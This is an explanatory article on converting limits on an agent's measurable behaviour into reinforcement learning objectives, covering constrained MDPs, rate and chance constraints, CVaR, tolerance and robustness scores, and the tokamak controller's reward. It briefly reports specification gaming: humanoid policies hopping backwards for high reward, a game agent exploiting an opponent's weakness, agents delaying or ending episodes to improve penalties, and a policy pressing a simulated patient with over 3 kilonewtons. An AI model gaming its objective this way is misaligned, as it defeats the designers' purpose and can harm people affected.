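# Turning bounds on an agent's measured attributes into reinforcement learning objectives

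## Rewards, attributes and bounds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Engineers use it to train robots, video-game characters and language models. Training searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, so whoever writes the reward decides, in effect, what the program will learn to do. The people who commission such a system often know what they want as limits on measurable properties of its behaviour. For example, a robot should enter a certain zone on at most one trip in five, or a chatbot's answers should average 2,000 tokens (word fragments). Turning these limits into something a training procedure can maximise takes some work, and researchers have proposed several different ways of doing it.

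### The learning loop

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. For example, the agent might be a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse. Every ten seconds it reads its sensors and picks a direction, and after each move the training software computes a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this cycle of observation, action and reward as common to most reinforcement learning algorithms. Suppose the reward is −1 for each ten-second step, plus 12 on delivery. A fast route takes two steps and a slow route takes six.

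A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. The rule can be deterministic ("at the junction, always turn left") or random ("turn left with probability 0.2"). The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which for this robot is one trip. The return is 12 − 2 = 10 for the fast route and 12 − 6 = 6 for the slow route.

Most formulations also discount later rewards. They multiply the reward that arrives *t* steps after the first by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

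G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the discount factor sets how much a future reward is worth now. With γ = 0.9, the fast trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. The slow trip drops to about 2.4, mostly because the reward for delivery comes four steps later and is discounted more. The robot's trips are short, so the example keeps γ = 1 and the returns stay at 10 and 6.

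Outcomes depend on chance in the environment, and sometimes in the policy, so training aims at an average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This single average ranks all policies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, conclude that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. Under the parcel robot's rewards, the best policy is to take the fast route every time, even if part of it runs over a wet floor, because the numbers 10 and 6 don't reflect the state of the floor.

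### Attributes and how to measure them

An attribute is a measurable property of the agent's behaviour, such as its speed, the energy it uses, the length of its answers or the time it spends in a zone. Knox and colleagues call driving a "multiattribute problem". The attributes they list include progress, travel time, collisions, fuel, passenger comfort, wear on the vehicle, and effects on cyclists, pedestrians and whoever maintains the road. They say the designer must first find all the relevant attributes and express each in numbers, then combine them into one number.

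Some attributes come straight from a sensor, such as speed from a wheel encoder or contact force from a gauge in a robot's hand. Others can be computed by a short program, such as one that compares the robot's position with a floor plan and returns 1 if the robot is inside the wet zone and 0 if not. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses similar detectors for video-game characters, with one program to check whether the character stands in lava and another to check whether it is looking at a marker. Averaging the ones and zeros gives a rate. If the robot crossed the wet zone on 37 of 100 trips, the attribute "share of trips through the zone" is 37%.

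Neither treatment works for other attributes, such as whether an answer is polite or whether a robot has properly washed a bedridden patient, because nobody has a formula for them. Designers instead use a learned classifier, which is trained on examples to make the distinction, or a general model that can rate images and text. One method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, uses a general model to rate task completion from video frames.

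The reliability of such a rating depends on what the video shows. Two of the study's authors watched clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's own scores on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly on Assistax, where robots assist patients (0.36), and on a benchmark of humanoid robots (0.26), where success depends on quantities that are hard to see. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The paper's hypothesis is that model judges will struggle wherever people do. Two raters are a small sample, but it is still sensible to measure force directly in tasks where it matters.

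### Why requirements come as bounds

A bound is a stated limit on an attribute, from above, from below or both, and the number in it is the threshold. "At most 20% of trips" is a bound from above with a threshold of 20%.

Requirements often reach the engineer as bounds. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give acceptable safety levels, fairness limits and compute budgets as examples of thresholds that come from outside the project. A model that needs more memory than its target device has cannot be deployed, however accurate it is. They also point out that a threshold has the same units as the attribute it limits. People who have never trained an agent can therefore state, check and argue about it.

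This matters because the person who writes the reward is often working on someone else's behalf. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study in which 11 practitioners had to choose a reward function that would satisfy another stakeholder, such as an expert in the field. A warehouse safety officer can say "one trip in five" but would have no basis for deciding how many points of reward to subtract for a wet crossing. Roy and Romoff (2022), in a blog article with the same title as the paper by Roy and colleagues, give the example of a game character that jumps too much. It is hard to say how large the penalty for a jump should be, but easy to say that the character should be jumping at most 10% of the time.

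Some preferences are not bounds. Faster delivery, for example, is always better, however fast it already is. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may be the better tool for such soft preferences. The parcel robot's designer has both a quantity to maximize and a limit to respect.

A reinforcement learning algorithm cannot use the limit as it stands, because a bound divides policies into those that meet it and those that break it but does not rank the policies within either group. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging dock meets the wet-floor bound. A policy that crosses wet floor on 21% of trips and one that crosses it on every trip both fail, and a pass-or-fail result gives an algorithm that improves by small changes no indication of which is closer to passing.

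A bound can also cover many steps, while the usual reward function scores one step at a time from the state, the action and the next state. "At most 20% of trips" describes a long run of trips, so no single crossing breaks it and the software has no particular step at which to register a violation.

### The reward-design cycle

Engineers mostly deal with this by hand. As Roy and colleagues describe it, the engineer characterises the wanted behaviour, writes a reward function whose best policy should show that behaviour, trains an agent on it, and then inspects what the agent does. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer rewrites the reward function and trains again. The reward function is typically a weighted sum of one term for the task and one for each further behaviour, with weights that the engineer picks. For the parcel robot, the first attempt might be the trip's reward minus some amount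 per crossing. The engineer guesses the amount, trains the robot, counts the crossings and adjusts the amount.

Inspecting a trained agent can reveal behaviour the designer did not intend. Roy and Romoff show an agent, trained to play the fighting game *For Honor*, that learned to run away in order to ambush its opponent, which worked because the computer-controlled opponent had a weakness. It is also not always clear what to fix. Current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, as Roy and colleagues note, so poor behaviour may come from a poor reward or from training that failed to optimise a good one.

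Much academic work skips the cycle. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most researchers report results on benchmarks that come with a reward function, while the choice of reward is a major factor in whether applied projects succeed.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts write a reward function for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

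Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed from the task. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts' tendency to judge each state separately, asking how good it is to be, say, hungry but not thirsty, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If the reward for "hungry but not thirsty" is as high as the rewards for the states without hunger, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. Choosing four numbers for a small grid is about as easy as reward design gets, so the failure rate is not reassuring for larger problems. The study also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they were using, and such a reward can do badly when either changes.

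Language models now carry out much of this cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button, and the software trained a policy on each. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. The model then revised the best policy's reward function using statistics from its training. Machine-written rewards often outscore human-written ones, but most are still weighted sums, and later rounds still mainly adjust the coefficients.

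An agent can have a high score at the end of the cycle and still not do what the designer wanted. Two kinds of failure are common enough to have names.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while failing its purpose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that, in walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place receive rewards comparable to those of the high-scoring trained policies.

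A side effect is a change the agent makes to something the objective does not include. Knox and colleagues warn that an outcome missing from the reward function leaves the score unchanged. Training a robot on delivery time alone therefore does nothing to stop it from scuffing walls or blocking a fire door.

### The delivery robot

The parcel robot is simple enough to work out in full. On each trip it takes either the fast route, which earns a reward of 10 and crosses the wet-floor zone, or the slow route, which earns 6 and avoids the zone. The designer wants the robot to cross the zone on at most 20% of trips. Every trip starts from the same situation, so the whole policy comes down to one number, the probability *p* of taking the fast route:

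average return = 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*

share of trips through the zone = *p*

| Policy | Trips through the zone | Average return | Meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100% | 10 | no |
| Fast half the time | 50% | 8 | no |
| Fast 20% of the time | 20% | 6.8 | yes |
| Always slow | 0% | 6 | yes |

Every extra fast trip raises the average reward, so the best policy takes the fast route as often as the bound allows, which is 20% of the time. It earns 6.8 on average.

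This policy has to involve chance. A robot that always does the same thing in the same situation must take either the fast route every time or the slow route every time. Only the slow route meets the bound, at a loss of 0.8 per trip. A robot that could count its trips might instead take the fast route every fifth time, with the same averages. In an ordinary decision problem, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. Roy and colleagues, citing Altman's 1999 book on the subject, note that this no longer holds in general once averages have to stay within limits.

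A person can read the answer off the table, but a reinforcement learning algorithm works towards whichever policy maximises its objective. With the plain rewards of 10 and 6, that is the policy in the first row. The problem is to find an objective that is maximised by the policy in the third row.

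## What a bound on an attribute can mean

The parcel robot's bound was easy to make exact, because each trip either crosses the wet floor or does not. Most bounds require more decisions before they are exact enough to be constraints. Suppose a designer wants a video-game character to be "in lava at most 1% of the time". The designer has to decide whether the 1% applies to every episode or to many episodes together, and whether one episode far above 1% is acceptable if the character avoids lava in the rest.

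### Constrained Markov decision processes

To state a constraint, the designer first writes a cost function, which gives each step a number, as the reward function does. For lava, the cost is 1 if the character is standing in lava and 0 otherwise. A cost function that takes only these two values is called an indicator cost.

The standard framework for combining rewards and costs is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, the probability of each starting state, and a discount factor γ. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions and a threshold *d* for each. If *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, the expected discounted total of that cost under a policy π is

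C(π) = E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …]

where E is the average over everything that depends on chance. With R(π) for the expected return, the problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ *d*₁, C₂(π) ≤ *d*₂, …

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and a solution is a feasible policy with the highest expected return. Roy and colleagues use this definition, and it is still standard in recent work such as *LOCU* (2026), which deals with training under several constraints at once.

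The parcel robot example is a CMDP with one state, two actions, a cost of 1 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, and a threshold of 0.2. As before, the solution is to take the fast route on 20% of trips.

The constraint in a CMDP limits an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint and say this one is popular because the total cost has the same structure as the return, so existing algorithms can handle both. Problems with this constraint are also easier to solve. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that linear programming solves them efficiently as long as the policy may act at random. Other types of constraint are NP-hard even with random policies, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays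 manageable as the problem grows. These are good reasons for an algorithm designer to prefer averages, but the person who asked for the bound may not have meant an average.

### Two ways to spend 100 lava steps

Suppose the character plays 100 episodes of 100 steps each and spends one per cent of the 10,000 steps, or 100 steps, in lava. It might touch lava for one step in every episode (the spread pattern in the table below), or stand in lava for all of one episode and avoid it in the other 99 (the concentrated pattern).

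Let *X* be the number of lava steps in an episode, and assume that the 100 episodes reflect the policy's true probabilities. In the spread pattern, *X* is always 1. In the concentrated pattern, it is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1 in both patterns.

| Reading of the bound | Formula | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 1 per episode, no discounting | E[*X*] ≤ 1 | accepts | accepts |
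| Expected discounted total, γ = 0.9, at most 1% of its maximum | E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + …] ≤ 0.1 | depends on timing | accepts |
| Average rate of at most 1% per step | E[*X*] / 100 ≤ 0.01 | accepts | accepts |
| Never in lava | P(*c*ₜ = 0) = 1 at every step *t* | rejects | rejects |
| At most 1% of episodes touch lava | P(*X* ≥ 1) ≤ 0.01 | rejects | accepts |
| No episode has more than one lava step | P(*X* ≤ 1) = 1 | accepts | rejects |
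| The worst 5% of episodes average at most one lava step | CVaR(*X*) ≤ 1 | accepts | rejects |
| Rate between 0.5% and 1% | 0.005 ≤ E[*X*] / 100 ≤ 0.01 | accepts | accepts |
| Rate of exactly 1% | E[*X*] / 100 = 0.01 | accepts | accepts |

**Discounted totals.** With γ = 0.9, a lava step adds 1 to the discounted total at the start of an episode and about 0.00003 at the end. An episode spent entirely in lava has a total of about 10, so a bound of 1% of the maximum is about 0.1. A character that touches lava only on its first step breaks this constraint, although its rate is 1%, while one that stands in lava for the last 56 steps of every episode meets it. Discounting is convenient for the algorithm, but few designers who say "1% of the time" would accept a character that spends those 56 steps in lava.

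**Average rates.** For agents that run indefinitely, without episodes, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the average cost as the limit of E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ₋₁] / *n* as *n* grows. When there are episodes of different lengths, the designer has to choose between averaging over steps and averaging over episodes. If an agent spends all of a 10-step episode in lava and none of a 990-step episode there, the rate over all steps is 1%, while the average of the two episodes' rates is 50%.

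**Probability that an episode violates.** This is a chance constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of keeping the probability of a collision during an episode below a set level, and they stress that this is not equivalent to limiting an expected total. There is a one-way connection, which Wachi and colleagues set out. An episode that touches lava has at least one lava step, so

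P(*X* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*X*]

An expected total of 1 therefore guarantees only that the probability of touching lava is at most 1, which is true of any probability. To guarantee that at most 1% of episodes touch lava, a designer who bounds the expected total would have to set the threshold at 0.01 lava steps per episode instead of 1. That threshold would also rule out the concentrated pattern, which meets the chance constraint.

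**The worst episodes.** A chance constraint takes no account of how bad a violation is. Once the character has touched lava, another 99 steps in it make no difference to the count. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) raises this problem for financial losses and recommends conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as

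CVaR(*X*) = E[*X* | *X* ≥ *q*]

where *q* is the cut-off for the worst share α. Many episodes in the lava case tie at the cut-off, so it is simpler to rank the 100 episodes and average the worst five. The result is 1 for the spread pattern and (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20 for the concentrated one. A related paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), reports that two earlier methods based on CVaR broke their constraints less often than methods based on expectations.

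**A budget for every episode.** In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study agents that must, with probability one, suffer at most Δ units of damage per episode. They show that such agents need memory. In their example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. An agent that cannot tell how often it has gone left must always go right, because with any fixed chance of going left it would sometimes exceed the budget. They therefore let the agent observe how much of its budget remains.

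*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a threshold at every point the agent can reach. A threshold of one lava step would reject the concentrated pattern, because a character one step into its bad episode still has 99 lava steps ahead of it.

McMahan also lists "anytime" versions, in which the running total must stay within the limit throughout. This changes nothing for lava, because the total never falls, but it matters for a resource that the agent can replenish. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. If a route uses 120% of the battery before the charger, which then restores 50%, the net total of 70% is within the limit, but the car would stop before reaching the charger.

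**Bands and equalities.** "Answer in 2,000 tokens on average" might mean at most 2,000, or close to 2,000. The first meaning allows every answer to be 50 tokens long. The second requires a band, such as 1,800 to 2,200, which a CMDP can represent as one upper and one lower constraint on the average. Neither restricts individual answers much, because a chatbot that gives 100 tokens half the time and 3,900 the other half also averages 2,000.

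According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. The choice between them therefore depends on how the damage happens. If every contact with lava kills the character, the relevant measure is the number of episodes with any contact. If lava drains health slowly, a long stay is worse than many brief ones, and a budget or a CVaR limit is the better choice.

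### Indicator costs and rates

The cost in a CMDP can be any function, which makes thresholds hard to choose. If the cost is, say, the squared force in a robot's joints, discounted and summed over an episode, few people could say whether 40 is a lot. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers had to train an agent without constraints and see what range of costs was typical before they could set a threshold.

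Their solution is to use only indicator costs. The discounted total of an indicator is a sum of weights 1, γ, γ², …, counting only the steps on which the behaviour occurs. For an episode of *T* steps, all the weights together add up to

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹

Dividing the expected total by Z therefore gives a weighted average of ones and zeros, which is the probability of finding the behaviour at a step drawn at random with those weights:

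C(π) / Z = P(behaviour occurs)

The threshold becomes a number between 0 and 1. In the lava case without discounting, Z is 100, so one lava step per episode corresponds to a threshold of 0.01. A designer can set this threshold without any trial runs. In practice, Roy and colleagues measure the rate without the discount, as a plain average over a batch of recent steps. Late steps then count as much as early ones, so the character can't lower its measured rate by saving its lava steps for the end.

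An indicator doesn't record how far a limit is exceeded. If the limit on contact force is 50 newtons, the indicator is 1 at both 51 and 3,000 newtons. A designer who cares about the difference can add a second indicator for exceeding, say, 500 newtons, and set a much lower threshold on its rate. The rate is also an average, so a bound on it accepts both lava patterns, and an agent may learn to exploit this.

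### Bounds from below

Roy and colleagues wanted their character to look at a marker at least 90% of the time. There are two ways to write this as an upper bound. One is to invert the indicator, so that the cost is 1 when the character is not looking, and keep its rate to 10% or less. The other is to flip the indicator's sign, so that each step of looking costs −1, and require an average of −0.9 or less. Both put the same constraint on how often the character looks at the marker.

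Flipping the cost's sign and inverting its indicator can have different effects in training, because many algorithms subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. If the multiple is 0.05, the character gains 0.05 for each step of looking with the flipped sign, and loses 0.05 for each step of not looking with the inverted indicator. The reward at every step is therefore 0.05 lower with the inverted indicator. If all episodes have the same length, this lowers every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

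In the game, however, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A character that stares at the marker for 100 steps collects a reward of 5 with the flipped sign, so it does better by never reaching the goal. With the inverted indicator, a character that always looks at the marker gets no penalty and has no reason to delay reaching the goal.

Inverting is therefore safer when episodes usually end in success, but it doesn't remove every bad incentive. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can push an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. If the character can also end it by dying, dying early may minimize the total penalty.

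### Attributes with no obvious sensor

All of this assumes a program can compute the cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, where the check has to be learned. "Walk softly at night" is an implicit constraint for a household robot.

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, learn such attributes from ranked examples. The robot's builders first put short clips of its movement in order, from least to most soft. A neural network then assigns a number to every state in a clip, and the clip's score *S* is the sum of these numbers. Training adjusts the network so that the formula

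P(clip 1 is softer than clip 2) = e^*S*₁ / (e^*S*₁ + e^*S*₂)

agrees with the builders' order. A second network serves as the reward function. It takes a target score for each attribute and gives more reward to movement whose scores are closer to the targets. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the software searches for the right target by repeatedly halving the range.

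The researchers tested nine attributes in four simulated settings, including a walker's step size and the sharpness of a lane change. Learning two attributes together took about 200 labelled clips. This version of the method then usually reached the wanted behaviour after three to six requests. A standard method that learns from pairwise preferences needed about 85 to 160 labels in three of the settings and almost always failed in the fourth.

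The method was least reliable near the extremes, such as very soft movement. In one failed run, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce larger steps. The researchers traced such failures mainly to the reward network, since the scores themselves still followed the true attribute well. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a bound on a learned score, but there are some difficulties:

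- The method aims at a target and treats too much and too little alike, so it enforces something close to an equality. A bound such as "at least this soft" would have to use the score in a constraint instead.
- A score of 18.51 has no unit, so the people who set the limit cannot interpret it. They could choose a reference clip instead and require movement at least as soft as in that clip.
- The score is a sum over states, so it may depend on how long the clip is.
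- Hard-coded measures decided whether each trial had succeeded. The tests therefore say less about attributes that nobody can compute, which are the ones that need the method most.

A general model that rates video, like the one the Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers used, doesn't need ranked clips for each attribute, but it can miss what the video doesn't show.

Errors in a learned detector also shift the meaning of a rate threshold. If the behaviour occurs on a share *p* of steps, and the detector misses a share *m* of those and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the others, then

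measured rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, an agent that never shows the behaviour has a measured rate of 2% and fails a 1% bound. An agent with a true rate of 2% passes the same bound if the detector has no false alarms but misses half of all cases, because its measured rate is then 1%. Designers should measure both kinds of error on labelled examples before they fix a threshold, especially a small one.

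### During training or only afterwards

A constraint can apply to the finished policy or to the whole of training. Roy and colleagues care about the finished character, and touching lava during training harms nobody because it happens in a simulator. A robot that learns on a real factory floor can do damage from its first day. Castellano and colleagues note that the usual methods for constraints on averages guarantee that the constraints are met only in the long run, and don't limit the number of violations before then. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as areas where researchers want a limit to hold at every step of learning.

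Another, weaker requirement is that each policy produced during training meets the constraint. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. The margin shrinks as the algorithm collects more episodes per update, down to a floor set by systematic errors in its estimates. A designer who wants the original limit to hold can train against one that is tighter by this margin. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, with a humanoid robot and a small drone, do not satisfy all the assumptions of the proof.

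Even with such a guarantee, accidents can happen during training. Roy and colleagues trained their single-constraint characters for 3 million steps. If every policy during training had met the 1% bound exactly, a character would still have spent 30,000 steps in lava.

### Choosing the threshold

Some thresholds come from a law or a device's specifications, but many are a matter of judgement. In their smaller game map, Roy and colleagues allowed the character to be off the ground up to 40% of the time and in lava up to 1% of the time, and required it to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. In a larger and harder map, they lowered the lava limit to 0.1% and the goal requirement to 80%.

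A designer can easily state a rate without knowing how much reward it will sacrifice. The parcel robot earns a reward of 6 + 4*d* per trip at a threshold of *d*, so raising the limit from 20% to 30% of trips adds 0.4 per trip. Nobody has such a formula for a realistic task, but the designer can train at several thresholds and show the results to whoever owns the requirement. Trial runs are therefore still useful, even though indicator costs make them unnecessary for interpreting the threshold.

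A threshold that is too loose has no effect. If a character trained without constraints jumps on 8% of steps, a limit of 10% changes nothing. A threshold that is too tight may leave no feasible policy. For example, if the parcel robot's slow route also crossed wet floor on 30% of trips, no policy could keep to 20%.

Roy and colleagues tested how an impossible limit affects training. They required a character never to touch the ground, then replaced this with an achievable limit after 7.5 million of 10 million steps. Their algorithm used a multiplier, a penalty weight that grows as long as the constraint is broken. In the ordinary version, the weight kept growing until learning became unstable and the character's performance collapsed. A version that kept the weights within a fixed range stayed stable.

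A threshold of exactly zero can be awkward even when it is achievable. *LOCU* assumes the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet the constraints with room to spare, and describes this assumption as standard. The parcel robot example satisfies it at a threshold of 20%, because the slow route uses none of the allowance. At 0% the slow route is still feasible, but no policy can stay below the limit, so the condition fails.

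### Requirements and preferences

In a CMDP, every constraint is a requirement. A policy that violates the limit even slightly is infeasible, however high its return, and a policy gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires.

People often state limits more strictly than they mean them. Ubisoft, where Roy and colleagues did part of this work, describes the method as turning "behavioral preferences", such as the 10% limit on jumping, into hard constraints. A game designer would be unlikely to reject an excellent character because it jumped 10.5% of the time. A warehouse safety officer, though, might well refuse to let 21% of trips cross wet floor, whatever the gain in speed.

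It helps to ask whoever set the limit what they would accept in exchange for a small breach. If they would accept nothing, the limit is a requirement and belongs in a constraint. If they would accept faster delivery, the limit is a preference, and a term in the reward may represent it better. Some limits are both. The officer may insist on 20% and also prefer fewer crossings below that. The designer then needs a constraint at 20% and a small penalty in the reward for each crossing.

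## Scoring how well a bound is met

When bounds are really a preference, the designer can write a function that scores a measured value against them and add the score to the reward at every step. The common functions differ mainly in how they score values just outside the bounds and values well inside them.

### Four scores for one speed

Suppose a robot's speed must lie between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, and its wheel encoder reads 1.7 m/s. Call the lower threshold *l*, the upper threshold *u* and the measured value *x*.

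The crudest score is an indicator that gives 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside. At 1.7 m/s it gives 0.

The hinge penalty is the distance by which the value lies outside the bounds:

*h* = max(0, *l* − *x*, *x* − *u*)

Here it is 0.2. The designer subtracts it from the reward, usually after multiplying it by a weight, and choosing that weight is a separate problem.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, builds rewards from a tolerance function. It returns 1 inside the bounds and falls towards 0 over a margin *m* that the designer chooses. In the linear version, the score is

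max(0, 1 − *h* / *m*)

With a margin of 0.5 m/s, the robot scores 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The last score comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each requirement in STL has a robustness value. For a single bound, as *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines it, this is the distance to the threshold, with a plus sign if the value meets the bound and a minus sign if it does not. For two requirements joined by "and", robustness is the smaller of the two values:

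min(*x* − *l*, *u* − *x*) = min(0.7, −0.2) = −0.2

A positive robustness value implies the requirement holds, and its size shows by how much, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains.

| Speed (m/s) | Indicator | Hinge penalty | Tolerance, margin 0.5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
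| 1.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

An agent that starts training at 3.0 m/s gets a smaller hinge penalty as soon as it slows down. Its tolerance score stays at 0 until its speed drops below 2.0 m/s, so the score doesn't reward it for slowing down before then. A wider margin would fix this, but it would also reduce the penalty for small violations. With a margin of 2 m/s, the agent scores 0.9 at 1.7 m/s and has little to gain from slowing down further.

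Inside the bounds, the hinge penalty and the tolerance function each give every speed the same score, while robustness is highest in the middle, at 1.25 m/s. This is useful when the sensor is noisy, because a robot measured at 1.45 m/s could be moving at 1.55. It also adds a preference for the middle speed that nobody stated. If faster delivery is better, the designer wants the robot near 1.5 m/s, but a reward for robustness favors 1.25. Capping robustness at 0 removes this preference, and the result is the negative of the hinge penalty.

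Hinge penalties and robustness values also keep the units of the attribute. If a robot moves 0.2 m/s too fast and presses 20 newtons too hard, the designer has to rescale the two excesses before they can be sensibly compared. The tolerance function rescales each excess by its margin. With margins of 0.5 m/s and 10 newtons, an excess of 0.05 m/s counts as being as bad as an excess of 1 newton, so it is worth choosing margins with that comparison in mind.

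### Combining several scores

Most agents have several bounds to meet, so the scores for each bound must be combined into the one number the algorithm needs. The method of combining them determines whether a policy that scores 0 on speed and 1 on contact force ranks above or below one that scores 0.5 on both, or ties with it.

| Rule | Scores (0, 1) | Scores (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
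| Product | 0 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 |

The mean lets a gain on one attribute offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. A gain of 0.1 on force exactly cancels a loss of 0.1 on speed, even when speed has already dropped to 0. A weighted sum does the same, at a rate that depends on the weights.

The product also lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another to some extent. For example, scores of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) both multiply to 0.36. But if the score on speed is 0, the product is 0 whatever the score on force. The geometric mean ranks policies in the same order as the product and keeps the result on the scale of the original scores.

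With the minimum, a high score on one attribute can't make up for a low score on another, so it is the natural choice for requirements that must all hold. Its drawback is that the reward may not rise when the agent improves during training. An agent that moves from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.9) has made a lot of progress on force, but its reward is still 0.2. With a product, the reward would have tripled.

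The return adds up the rewards of all steps, whichever rule the designer picks for scoring a single step. So a robot can make up for a bad step with good ones later, even if the score at each step is a minimum.

### The tokamak controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields for research on nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a real tokamak, the TCV in Lausanne. A policy reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

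The designers specify the plasma's desired properties and leave the coil voltages to the policy. They set targets for the plasma's electric current, its position and 32 points on its boundary, and many of these targets change during the experiment. For some experiments they add the plasma's elongation or the location of its X-points, which are saddle points in the magnetic flux. Degrave and colleagues call it a reasonable aim to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the shape within 2 cm, so each requirement is in effect a narrow band around a target that may change.

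The reward function measures the error in each objective and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. It combines related errors, such as the distances at the 32 boundary points, into one number, and then combines the objectives into a single reward. One second of perfect control earns a total reward of 100.

The conversion uses two reference values called "good" and "bad". In a follow-up study by several of the same researchers, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) set out one version of the function, which simplifies to

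score = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19ᵏ)), where *k* = (error − good) / (bad − good)

The score is 1 when the error is at or below "good" and 0.1 when it equals "bad". Beyond that it approaches 0 but never reaches it, so even a policy with a large error scores slightly higher when it improves. For the plasma's shape, the original values of "good" and "bad" were 0.005 and 0.05. These are probably in metres, given the size of the errors in the results, which makes them 0.5 cm and 5 cm. If so, an error of 2 cm, the upper limit of the researchers' target, scores about 0.55.

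To combine scores, Degrave and colleagues used either a geometric mean or a function called smooth max. With equal weights, the smooth max of scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … is

(*x*₁e^(α*x*₁) + *x*₂e^(α*x*₂) + …) / (e^(α*x*₁) + e^(α*x*₂) + …)

The name "smooth maximum" is misleading here, because the designers choose a negative α, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. At α = 0 the function is the ordinary mean. Tracey and colleagues say that the reward nearly equals the worst score when α is below about −5. At α = −5, scores of 0 and 1 combine to 0.007, while two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5.

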